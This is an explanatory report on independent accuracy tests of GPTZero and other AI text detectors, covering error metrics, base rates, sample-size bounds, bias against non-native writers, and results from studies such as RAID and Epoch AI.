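# Independent accuracy tests of GPTZero and other AI text detectors, 2023 to 2025

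## What a detector test measures

An AI text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or an AI language model wrote a text. GPTZero is one of the best-known commercial detectors; Turnitin, Originality.ai and Pangram sell others. Teachers, publishers and recruiters use them. The companies publish accuracy figures, and since 2023 academics, research institutes and journalists have published their own. These independent figures vary widely, partly because the detectors differ and partly because the testers measured different things on different texts.

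### GPTZero and its labels

Edward Tian, then a 22-year-old computer science student at Princeton, built GPTZero over winter break and put it online on January 2, 2023, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Michigan Public's *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote* (2023), more than 30,000 people tried it within a week, and the app crashed.

The first version of GPTZero relied on two statistics, perplexity and burstiness. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Tian gives the example "Hi there, I am an AI". Perplexity is low if the next word is "assistant" but high if it is "potato", which makes a human author more likely. For a whole text, perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually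 came next. A text would score 85, for example, if the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 85. Tian offered 85 as a rough threshold above which a text was more likely human than not.

Burstiness measures how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence in a document. Suppose one text has four sentences with perplexities of 20, 140, 35 and 95, and another has four sentences with perplexities of 28, 31, 30 and 27. The first text is burstier, which counted as a sign of a human author because people tend to mix long or odd sentences with short, plain ones.

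GPTZero dropped both measures in autumn 2023, as Tian notes at the top of the same article. The older text below his note still lists them among seven "indicators", and many other descriptions of GPTZero still include them too. GPTZero now uses a neural network trained on large collections of human and AI text, so a test from early 2023 examined a different detector.

GPTZero's technology page describes three possible labels for a text: entirely human-written, entirely AI-written, or mixed. Each label comes with a probability and a confidence level of high, medium or low. The company says it tuned the levels so that, on its own evaluation set, high-confidence labels have an average error rate below 1%. In *GPTZero*, the company's technical report, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain that they wanted a third label because, with only two, a score of 50% could mean either high confidence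 that half the text is AI-written or complete uncertainty about all of it. They also say that, before the user sees a result, the software changes low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" labels to "human", because a false accusation can harm a writer. This reduces false alarms but misses more AI text.

Superhuman, the software firm formerly called Grammarly, announced in June 2026 that it had agreed to buy GPTZero. By October, Lichtenberg (2026), in *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet*, described Superhuman as GPTZero's new parent company, with Tian and cofounder Alex Cui leading a team inside it. Superhuman already sold a detector under the Grammarly name, so it now sells two. Grammarly's site also offers a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text to read like human writing, and detectors have to catch text rewritten by tools of this kind.

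### Four cells and five measures

To test a detector, someone has to assemble texts whose authorship is already known, run them through it, and count. Adam and Cui, in *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, illustrate the count with 2,000 texts:

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Human-written | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 5 out of 1,000, or 0.5%. The false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Recall is one minus the false-negative rate, or 99%. Each of these rates comes from a single row of the table, while precision comes from a column and is the share of flagged texts that are AI-written, here 990 out of 995, or 99.5%. Accuracy, the figure most often advertised, is the share of all texts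 that the detector gets right, here 1,985 out of 2,000, or 99.25%.

Detectors normally give each text a score and flag it if the score is at or above a threshold. With a higher threshold, a detector wrongly flags fewer human-written texts but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, treat this trade-off as the choice facing anyone who sets policy on using a detector. A false-positive rate therefore means little without the recall at the same threshold, because a detector that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero.

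### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy depends on the make-up of the test set as well as on the detector. Let b be the base rate, the share of the texts that are AI-written, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Then:

accuracy = b × r + (1 − b) × (1 − f)

A detector's overall accuracy can be misleading when the test set contains far more of one kind of text than the other. On a set of 950 AI texts and 50 human ones, a program that flags everything as AI is 95% accurate, even though it wrongly flags all 50 human texts. A program that flags nothing would get the same score on a set of 50 AI texts and 950 human ones without detecting any AI text.

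Real accuracy figures also change with the mix of human and AI texts, though by less. *How AI Detection Benchmarking Works at GPTZero* (Tian, Cui and Adam) gave Turnitin a false-positive rate of 2%, a false-negative rate of 8% and an accuracy of 95% as of November 2023. The 95% holds only for a set that is half human and half AI. With the same error rates, accuracy would be 97.4% if nine texts in ten were human and 92.6% if nine in ten were AI. The paper also explains GPTZero's own 99% accuracy as "we correctly classify AI writing 99 out of 100 times", which is a definition of recall. Interpreting an accuracy figure therefore requires both error rates and the mix of texts.

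The formula can also be used to check a published table. For texts that humanizers had rewritten, Adam and Cui list Originality.ai with a false-positive rate of 0%, a recall of 57.30% and an accuracy of 57.30%. These figures are consistent only if b is 1, meaning the test set contained no human texts. In that case the false-positive rate could not have been measured, and if the set did contain human texts, the accuracy figure is an error.

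### From error rates to a flagged essay

A teacher with a flagged essay in hand wants to know the precision: how likely is it that this flag is right? Precision depends on the base rate too:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and a detector with 90% recall correctly flags 90. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human-written essays, and its precision is 90/99, or about 91%. If the rate is 5%, it flags 45 human-written essays, five times as many, and precision falls to 90/135, so one flag in three is wrong.

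The base rate matters as much. The table keeps recall at 90%:

| Share of essays that are AI-written | Precision at 1% false-positive rate | Precision at 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 66.7% |
| 2% | 64.7% | 26.9% |

Most test sets belong in the top row, because testers tend to use equal numbers of human and AI texts. Most classrooms probably have a different mix, though nobody knows a classroom's exact base rate. A precision figure from a balanced test should therefore be adjusted before it is applied to a school. Even the detector in Adam and Cui's illustration, with its 99.5% precision, would be wrong in one flag out of three if only 1% of the essays were AI-written. The calculation also assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same outside the test, which is a strong assumption when the essays differ from the test texts.

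Small risks per essay add up over a course of study. If a student writes 20 essays without AI and the detector's false-positive rate is f, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − f)^20, which is 18% at a rate of 1% and 64% at 5%. The formula assumes that a false flag on one essay doesn't change the chance of one on the next, and that every essay carries the same risk. Neither assumption is quite realistic, since a student's style persists. If the detector tends to misjudge a certain way of writing, fewer than 18% of students will be falsely flagged at the 1% rate, but some of them will be flagged several times. Either way, 500 such students would write 10,000 essays and receive about 100 false flags in total at that rate.

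### How little a small sample proves

A report of "no false positives" invites the conclusion that the rate is zero. How far it supports that depends on how many human texts the tester used. If the true rate is p and the texts are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open, the one-sided 95% bound:

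p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a detector wrongly flags none of 18 human texts, the upper bound on its false positive rate is about 15%. A detector with that rate would still make no errors on such a test about one time in twenty. With 495 texts, the bound is about 0.6%, which is useful but still allows up to six wrongly flagged essays per thousand written by people.

The same arithmetic applies to vendors' tests. GPTZero reports that its version 5.0 produced no false positives on 10,402 student essays from a collection called PERSUADE 2.0, which bounds the rate at about 0.03% for essays of that sort. Only 914 of the essays came from English language learners, so the bound for that group is 0.33%. A claim about a subgroup therefore needs a large sample of that subgroup. These bounds also require the texts to be independent. Twenty essays by one author, or 200 answers to one question,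 provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated texts.

### What to check before trusting a test

No formula corrects for badly chosen texts. A vendor benchmark is run and published by a company that sells a detector, and that company chooses the texts. Adam and Cui, for example, take human texts from GPTZero's own database, try to exclude any that the company used for training, and generate AI counterparts with their own prompts. They describe almost every benchmark as public, but three of their four main English sets (creative writing, essays and product reviews) are open only to researchers who ask. Adam and colleagues name cherry-picking as a risk in a field without standard test sets, and they found that scores on texts resembling the training data are too optimistic. In an independent test, people who do not sell a detector control the texts, the scoring and the publication.

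Testers need evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote each text. They can easily get it for AI texts by generating the texts themselves and recording the model and prompt. For human texts, the best evidence is usually a date showing that the text was written before AI writing tools became common. Adam and Cui used conference peer reviews from before 2022. GPTZero offers a $1,000 prize for a false positive by version 5.0, but the passage must be from 2020 or earlier, with proof such as an archived web page. A student's assurance that no AI was involved is much weaker evidence. However, old texts can't be used to measure how a detector performs on what people write now.

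GPTZero released 15 models in 2025 alone, so readers can't tell which one a result describes unless the report gives the version or at least the date of the test. Adam and Cui complain, with some justification, that *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* never states which GPTZero model it tested; they had to work it out from the raw data. Testers also need to record which output they scored. GPTZero objects that Jabarian and Imas, whose test put Pangram first, took the AI probability from the wrong field of the data that its software returns. The company re-ran the test itself and came out ahead. Its objection may well be right, but the re-run is a vendor benchmark, not an independent test.

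The way a test counts "mixed" verdicts can change its result even when the detector stays the same. Adam and Cui count "mixed" as AI, so a wholly human essay with that label is a false positive. Under GPTZero's prize rules, a false positive requires a verdict of 75% AI or more and mixed results do not count, so the same label on the same essay is not an error. Counting "mixed" as AI also raises recall on AI-written texts. Before looking at the results, a tester should decide how to count mixed verdicts and how to classify essays that a person wrote and an AI then polished. Adam and Cui's scheme classifies these polished essays as AI.

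Finally, funding, access and affiliations can affect a test's independence. Jabarian and Imas report funding from two University of Chicago programmes and a Google Cloud research programme, and declare no conflicts of interest. GPTZero gives academics free access on request and offers $1,000 a month for the best published finding made with its product. Free access does not by itself spoil a test, and many tests would never happen without it, but a vendor that grants access can also refuse it. Adam and Cui report that Copyleaks, another detector company, blocked their account for running evaluations, and that Turnitin admits only educators. Tian and colleagues cite a Penn State laboratory as an independent reviewer of GPTZero's benchmarking, but Dongwon Lee, who co-wrote the technical report, lists both GPTZero and Penn State as employers. This does not show that Lee took part in the reviews,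 but it is a reason to ask who did.

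## Scoring texts of known authorship

GPTZero's false-positive rate has ranged from zero to half or more in tests on texts of known authorship. Much of that variation comes from how testers counted "partly AI" verdicts, and much of the rest comes from the age of the detector and the kind of people who wrote the human texts.

### Fourteen tools and 54 texts

*Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the broadest early tests. Eight researchers and one collaborator each prepared six texts. The first was an undergraduate-level piece in English, about 10,000 characters long, in the writer's own field. The second was a similar piece written in another language, such as Czech, Latvian or Spanish, and translated into English with DeepL or Google Translate. ChatGPT generated the other four. Two of these were left unchanged,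 a person reworded one, and the paraphrasing tool Quillbot rewrote the other.

The authorship of the human texts is about as certain as it can be. The nine writers produced them for the test and never put them online or attached them to an email, so no language model could have been trained on them.

The group ran all 54 texts through 14 tools, 756 tests in total. The free tools, GPTZero among them, had their turn in March 2023, Turnitin in April and a service called PlagiarismCheck in May. Because some tools answer in percentages and others in words, the researchers converted every answer to a five-grade scale that runs from human through "unclear" to AI. GPTZero had only three possible answers at the time, and they fell as follows:

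| Nine texts in each group | "Entirely by human" | "May include parts written by AI" | "Entirely by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, in English | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Human, machine-translated | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, first set | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, second set | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, reworded by hand | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| ChatGPT, rewritten by Quillbot | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Weber-Wulff and colleagues count the middle verdict as a flag because they believe a typical teacher would accuse a student based on it. By that rule, GPTZero flagged 9 of the 18 human texts and missed 3 of the 36 AI texts. None of the other 13 tools flagged any of the nine human texts written in English. Turnitin flagged none of the 18 human texts and missed 10 of the 36 AI texts, all of them reworded by hand or by Quillbot.

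GPTZero did unusually well on those disguised texts, missing one hand-edited text and one Quillbot text. The average tool missed about half of the hand-edited texts and 71% of the Quillbot ones. "May include parts written by AI" is also a fair description of an AI text that a person has edited.

### Counting the partial verdicts

All nine of GPTZero's false flags were partial verdicts. It never called a human text entirely AI-written, so its error rates depend heavily on one decision by the tester:

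| How the tester counts "may include parts written by AI" | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a flag | 50% | 8% | 78% |
| As no flag | 0% | 44% | 70% |
| As a mistake, whoever wrote the text | 50% | 44% | 54% |

GPTZero ranks third of the 14 tools for accuracy in the first row. It ranks eighth in the last row, which uses the strictest of the paper's scoring methods. No school would apply that method, since it counts the same result as an accusation when the student is innocent and as a clearance when the student cheated. The paper does not score the middle row for accuracy, but that row is closer to what a cautious school would get, with no false accusations among these 18 texts and 16 of the 36 AI texts getting through.

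Turnitin's results change little between the two scoring methods because only three of its flags were partial. It ranks first on both, with 76% accuracy on the strict method and 81% on the lenient one. Compilatio always comes second. Weber-Wulff and colleagues conclude that the scoring method has almost no influence on the ranking, but GPTZero's rank does change, and DetectGPT climbs from eleventh place to joint fourth.

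The paper also misstates one of its own results. It warns that half of GPTZero's positive classifications would be false accusations, but only 9 of the 42 flags in its test (21%) were false. GPTZero did misclassify half of the human texts. The share of flags that are false also depends on how many of the texts are AI-written, and ChatGPT wrote two-thirds of the texts in this test. In a class where ChatGPT wrote one essay in ten, the same error rates would make 83% of the flags wrong, so the paper's warning is too mild for most classrooms.

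The six flags on translated texts may not be mistakes, because an AI system chose the English words, although a person composed each text. Without the translated texts, GPTZero falsely flagged three of nine, and a sample that small is compatible with an underlying false-positive rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

The researchers acknowledge that they had few texts, all in English, and that none came from the back-and-forth with a chatbot that they think is more typical of students. When they uploaded some documents a second time, they got different scores, and they did not measure how often this happens. The comparison between products was not quite even, because GPTZero accepted at most 5,000 characters, about half of a typical human text, while Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck could use the whole document. Both of those companies also knew that the documents were part of a test, and Turnitin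 had approached the group and offered a login. Turnitin's clean record rests on only 18 human texts.

GPTZero also performed poorly in other tests from 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported on a university comparison of eight detectors in which GPTZero produced the most false positives, 52. The review *AI for scientific integrity* describes a study in which GPTZero missed an average of 32% of ChatGPT's answers to test questions from 32 university courses.

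### Essays by non-native writers

The best-known finding about detectors is that they often mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors, including GPTZero and Originality.ai but not Turnitin, in March 2023. They used 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum and all dated from 2020 or earlier. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones.

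The paper gives each detector's rate only in a chart. According to the blog AI Weirdness, the bars run from 48% to 75% for the non-native writers and from 0% to 12% for the native ones, so GPTZero wrongly flagged about half to three-quarters of the TOEFL essays. Silge, in *Classification metrics for #TidyTuesday GPT detectors*, calculated from the same study's data that GPTZero flagged 20.2% of the AI texts, less than half its rate for the TOEFL essays. Some of those AI texts were harder than usual to detect, since Liang and colleagues had asked ChatGPT to reword them in literary or technical language.

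Eighteen of the 91 TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors. If the detectors' mistakes had been unrelated, that would have happened to about three essays. Running a suspicious essay through several detectors therefore doesn't give a teacher several independent checks. Businessweek reported that Ken Sahib, a student who grew up mostly in Italy, received a zero from a teacher who wrote that every tool had given the same result. But 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector, so anyone who keeps trying tools will nearly always find one that flags the essay.

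Liang and colleagues blame the detectors' reliance on perplexity. People with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, and the 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. To test this, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share of essays flagged fell from 61.22% to 11.77%. When they had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5.19% to 56.65%.

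The second result is ambiguous because an essay that ChatGPT has reworded is no longer purely human, so flagging it is not clearly an error. The first is hard to dismiss because the essays looked less suspicious to the detectors after an AI had edited them. Vocabulary is therefore a likely cause of the gap, although the original comparison could not isolate it, since exam candidates and 13-year-olds also differ in age and task.

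These results may not fully apply to today's detectors. Liang and colleagues call their samples relatively small and note that most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Quill and OpenAI withdrew their detectors in the summer of 2023, according to The Hechinger Report's *It's easy to fool ChatGPT detectors*, and GPTZero stopped using perplexity that autumn.

GPTZero has since retested its detector on the TOEFL essays more than once. It first reported a false-positive rate of 1.1%, or one of the 91 essays. Its competitor Pangram points out that GPTZero had marked another six essays (6.6%) as "Possible AI content". Counting them would raise the rate to 7.7%, so this result also depends on how partial verdicts are counted. In November 2026 GPTZero announced that version 5.0 had flagged none of the 91.

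Liang and colleagues published those essays in 2023, and any detector company could have trained on them or adjusted its product to them since. Even with no false positives on 91 essays, the true false positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. GPTZero produced no false positives on a larger collection of 13,461 texts by non-native writers, each at least 300 words long. That result is more informative, but it still comes from a vendor benchmark.

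Independent evidence on whether the bias persists is mixed. Pratama, a librarian at Stony Brook University, tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on scholarly abstracts in 2025 and found that errors still fell disproportionately on non-native speakers. A much larger set of essays, from applicants to an American master's programme, suggests that the bias has not persisted.

### Tests by journalists

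In 2023, David Gewirtz of ZDNET tested each of three detectors, not including GPTZero, on three human texts and three from ChatGPT. In their summary of the test, Weber-Wulff and colleagues give an accuracy of 50% for two of the tools and 66% for the third. With six texts, a single verdict changes a tool's accuracy by 17 percentage points, and someone tossing a coin would get at least four right about a third of the time. A test this small can show that a tool makes mistakes, but not which tool is better.

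*A Sociolinguistic Approach to AI Detectors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a viral example in which a detector flagged the US Constitution. The likely reason is that language models have met the text so often in training that they can predict its wording, which gives it very low perplexity. The case shows a weakness of perplexity as a method, but a single example can't show how often detectors would wrongly flag a student's essay.

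For *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating* (Davalos and Yin, 2024), Bloomberg Businessweek tested GPTZero and Copyleaks on a random sample of 500 application essays to Texas A&M University from the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The magazine obtained the essays through a public records request. They had not been public before, so the detectors were unlikely to have trained on them. GPTZero and Copyleaks wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of the essays, in some cases with a stated certainty of nearly 100%. Allowing for sampling error, 5 to 10 false flags in 500 suggest a true rate between about 0.3% and 3.7%. Turnitin declined to make its service available for the test.

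The reporters also ran 305 essays from the summer of 2023 through the same detectors, which flagged about 9%. That figure is not an error rate, because nobody knows who wrote those essays. The earlier essays show roughly how many flags to expect when no one is using ChatGPT, and the difference of seven or eight points probably reflects real AI use. The comparison is valid only because both sets came from the same university and the same kind of assignment.

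### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, applied the same idea on a larger scale. They had 7,462 applications to a public policy master's programme from 2020 to 2025, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. ChatGPT appeared one day before the deadline of the 2022 cycle, so the researchers assumed that essays from the first three cycles were human and counted every flag on them as a false positive. They used GPTZero's model 3.9 and reported the results for each combination of label and confidence level. The ranges cover the three yearly figures:

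| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one such essay |
|---|---|---|
| "AI", high confidence only | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| "AI" or "mixed", high confidence only | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

These rates are far below those of 2023, but they still depend on how partial verdicts are counted. A school that acts on every "AI" or "mixed" label would wrongly flag roughly five to fourteen times as many essays as one that acts only on confident "AI" labels. Isley and colleagues used the strictest definition for their main analysis because it kept the average rate per applicant below 1%. They chose it after seeing the error rates, which would be a concern if they hadn't published the results for all four definitions.

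The right-hand column also provides a check on the earlier calculation of how false flags add up over a student's essays. Under the loosest definition, GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays. If mistakes on an applicant's five essays were independent, 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one, and the actual figure was 6.4%. The other two years are similarly close. GPTZero's errors apparently were not concentrated among a few people whose style made false flags more likely, at least over five essays on different subjects. Isley and colleagues also found no higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had submitted English test scores. This is the best independent evidence so far that GPTZero has reduced the bias found in 2023.

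Before scoring the essays, the researchers had a language model strip out headers, formatting marks and the text of the essay questions, and they checked that it had left the applicants' own words alone. Removing this material changed GPTZero's label for 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, and 865 of those essays lost an "AI" label. A teacher who pastes in a whole document, including the question, may therefore get more flags than the published rates suggest.

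GPTZero provided free access for the study, but the researchers controlled the texts and the scoring. A larger limitation is that the study measures only false positives. Nobody knows which applicants used AI after 2022, so Isley and colleagues could not calculate how many AI-written essays GPTZero missed. Their estimate that 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one AI-written essay is therefore probably too low.

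### A perfect score and a harder test

To measure both errors, a tester needs AI texts of known origin too. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram before choosing a detector for their study of the websites that AI search engines cite. They took 200 human-written research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles from RAID, a public collection for testing detectors. They then had a language model write a counterpart to each, giving it only the type of text and the first four words. Both detectors classified all 400 texts correctly.

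The false-positive rate on the human texts could still be as high as 1.5%, so the result is compatible with both Businessweek's figures and those of Isley and colleagues. The test was also easy, because the human texts had been public for years and the AI texts came from a single plain prompt, with no attempt to disguise them.

Allaham and Diakopoulos also collected 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-generated content. GPTZero labelled 68 of them AI, 5 mixed and 32 human. If AI wrote all 105, GPTZero missed about 30% of them, compared with none of the 200 texts the researchers had generated themselves. But the researchers could not confirm whether AI wrote each article, and a site that relies on AI may still publish an occasional article by a person. GPTZero and Pangram disagreed about 19 of the 105, and without known authorship there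 is no way to tell which was right.

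## Setting a threshold and varying the AI text

All 200 AI texts in Allaham and Diakopoulos's test came from a single plain prompt. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) instead varied the AI text in many ways and measured how much each detector's recall changed.

### How RAID works

RAID starts with 14,971 human documents in eight genres: research abstracts, book summaries, BBC news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia introductions. Most date from before 2022, but the abstracts are from 2023 or later because the researchers wanted papers that no generator could have memorised. Some of their writers may have used ChatGPT, so the abstracts' "human" label is less certain.

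Eleven language models then wrote their own versions of each document from its title alone, using prompts such as "Write a recipe for" followed by the name of the dish. Six of them, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, were chat models, which are trained to respond to requests. The other five, such as GPT-2 from 2019, continue whatever text they receive.

The researchers also varied the decoding setting, the rule for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, while sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities. Each can be used with or without a repetition penalty, which makes words that have already appeared less likely. This gives four settings for the six open models but only two for the five closed ones, which did not offer the penalty. In total, the researchers generated 509,014 AI texts.

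Finally, the researchers altered the texts in 11 ways, for example by deleting articles, swapping in synonyms or replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. RAID contains about 6.3 million texts, including the altered copies. The team tested 12 detectors on these texts, eight open-source and four commercial (GPTZero, Originality.ai, Winston and ZeroGPT). The GPTZero results date from January 24, 2024, a few months after the company stopped using perplexity.

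### The same false-positive rate for every detector

A threshold of 0.5 produces very different false positive rates on different detectors. At 0.5, the open-source detector GLTR flagged 99.3% of the human texts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2%, and GPTZero flagged 0.00%. Comparing recall at that threshold would put GLTR near the top simply because it flags almost everything.

Dugan and colleagues therefore gave each detector its own threshold for each genre. A search program started at the average score of the human texts and moved the threshold up or down, halving the step whenever it overshot, until the detector flagged 5% of the human texts. Fixing this false positive rate makes the detectors comparable on recall, the share of AI texts each one catches. Overall accuracy would have been a poor substitute because RAID has 34 AI texts for every human one.

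RAID used thresholds between 0.031 and 0.125 to make GPTZero flag 5% of human texts, and counted a poem as flagged even if GPTZero rated it only 4% likely to be AI-written. Customers instead see the company's own labels. Few schools would accept a 5% rate of false accusations, and at a stricter threshold GPTZero would catch the same amount of AI text or less. Most customers also could not set a separate threshold for each genre, because that requires a supply of human texts in the genre. With a single threshold of 0.068, GPTZero flagged 13% of the human book summaries and none of the human poems.

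The paper's false-positive rates for commercial detectors at ordinary thresholds also seem to contain an error. ZeroGPT flags 0.90% of human texts at a threshold of 0.95 in one table but 16.9% at a threshold of 1.00 in another, although raising a threshold cannot produce more flags. Both figures are consistent with 135 flags, which is 0.90% of 14,971 texts and 16.9% of 800. The team probably ran the commercial detectors on only 100 human texts per genre, then divided the number of flags by the full 14,971. GPTZero's 0.00% would still be zero, but with 800 texts the true rate could be as high as 0.4%.

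### How the mix of generators changes the result

At the 5% rate, GPTZero caught 66.5% of the unaltered AI texts and Originality.ai caught 85.0%. Almost all of this gap comes from models without chat training. Each cell below gives GPTZero's recall first and Originality.ai's second, in percent:

| Generators | Greedy | Greedy, with penalty | Sampling | Sampling, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
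| Open, chat-trained | 98.8 / 98.6 | 93.7 / 86.3 | 98.4 / 97.7 | 82.5 / 72.5 |
| Closed, chat-trained | 92.3 / 96.8 | – | 88.5 / 89.0 | – |
| Open, no chat training | 74.7 / 99.9 | 34.6 / 64.1 | 9.4 / 89.0 | 4.8 / 51.2 |
| Closed, no chat training | 60.6 / 91.7 | – | 53.4 / 85.4 | – |

On chat models the two detectors performed similarly, and GPTZero did better in several settings. On open models without chat training, GPTZero's recall fell to 4.8% when the text was sampled with a repetition penalty. Dugan and colleagues think detectors do best on the genres and models in their training data, and they infer from this pattern what GPTZero was trained on. Their inference is plausible, since GPTZero's customers worry mostly about chatbots, but the company's training data is not public.

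The headline figure is a weighted average. If c is the share of AI texts that come from chat models, then:

overall recall = c × (recall on chat models) + (1 − c) × (recall on other models)

Averaged over all settings, GPTZero detected about 92% of the text from chat models and 37% of the text from other models, while Originality.ai detected 90% and 79%. Chat models produced 53% of the AI text in RAID, partly because each open model contributed twice as many texts as each closed one. Weighting the detection rates by these shares gives the published overall rates of 66.5% for GPTZero and 85.0% for Originality.ai. GPTZero would have the higher overall rate only if chat models produced more than about 95% of the text.

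A teacher in 2024 probably faced a mix of that kind, because students mostly used chatbots. GPTZero caught 99.4% of ChatGPT's texts and 97.1% of GPT-4's, compared with 98.2% and 89.9% for Originality.ai. The other rows would matter more to someone looking for spam from a privately run model. GPTZero's recall was also unusually stable when the researchers altered the AI texts. None of the 11 alterations cut it by more than 10 points, while several other detectors caught less than 10% of the text under at least one alteration.

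### Two warnings from the researchers

Dugan and colleagues oppose any use of detectors to discipline people until the field adopts better evaluation standards. In Pappas (2024), *Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, co-author Chris Callison-Burch adds that a school with a narrowly trained detector could accuse innocent students and miss those who used a model it wasn't trained to detect. GPTZero's false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 does not support so broad a warning, but its uneven error rates across genres support it somewhat, since a threshold that is safe for one kind of writing may be unsafe for another.

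The second warning is that developers who try to raise their scores on a public benchmark will fit their products to it, even if they never train on its examples. The scores will then overstate how well the products work elsewhere. To limit this, the team withheld the labels for 10% of the data and listed detectors trained on RAID separately. Pappas reports that Originality.ai contacted the researchers soon after the release and was using RAID to find weaknesses in its detector.

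*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams could train their detectors on most of RAID. The test used new documents from the same genres and the same 11 generators. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors, but GPTZero did not take part. The technology company Leidos won with a recall of 99.4% at the 5% false-positive rate, and Pangram reached 99.3%. Leidos had built its detector on a small RoBERTa language model. An older detector, which OpenAI had built on a larger RoBERTa model and trained only on GPT-2's writing, caught 55.7% in the same test. The training data probably explains most of that difference.

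The organisers caution that such scores do not show how a detector would handle an unfamiliar model. They also found accidental clues in the data, such as numbered steps, which appeared in every AI recipe and no human one. After they removed the worst of these clues by hand and retrained a simple detector, its score fell from 92.67% to 89.67%. They say they can't yet tell whether such clues explain the high scores.

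### Newer models and imitated styles

The models that generated RAID's AI text date from 2023 or earlier. The best evidence on recent models comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, by 99 well-known authors. They were divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing.

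Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each wrote two passages per author. For the first, the model received five of the author's real passages and an instruction to write something new in the same style. For the second, it received only a short prompt on the same topic, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. This produced 297 passages of each kind. Epoch AI used each detector's default verdict and counted an AI passage as caught only if the verdict was simply "AI":

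| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Style imitations missed, of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Scientific imitations missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

On plain prompts, GPTZero's recall was 99.3% with no false positives, even though the models were much newer than those in RAID. When the models were given five samples of an author's writing to imitate, its miss rate rose from under 1% to 10.8%. The rate depended heavily on genre. GPTZero missed 2 of the 99 fiction imitations, 6 of the blog imitations and 24 of the scientific ones. Counting "mixed" verdicts as catches lowers the miss rate to 8.8%, so six of the 32 misses were apparently "mixed".

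The test has several limits. With 99 scientific imitations, the true miss rate for that genre could be from about 17% to 34%, and the figures for a single model within a genre are based on only 33 passages. The human passages are not independent, because five came from each author. Finding no flagged passages among 99 authors is still consistent with up to 3% of such writers having a passage flagged. The human passages had also been public for years, so the detectors may have been trained on them. Epoch AI did not test student essays, or AI text that had been paraphrased with a tool or edited by hand.

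### Human text that an AI has edited

In all of these tests, each unaltered text has one author. Much real writing has two, because people draft something and then ask a chatbot to improve it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, studied this case with 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half came from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract and also wrote a fresh one from the full article. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as a flag. GPTZero's results were:

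| Version of the abstract | 2013–2015 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten by AI from the abstract alone | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Newly written by AI from the article | 84.3% | 85.1% |

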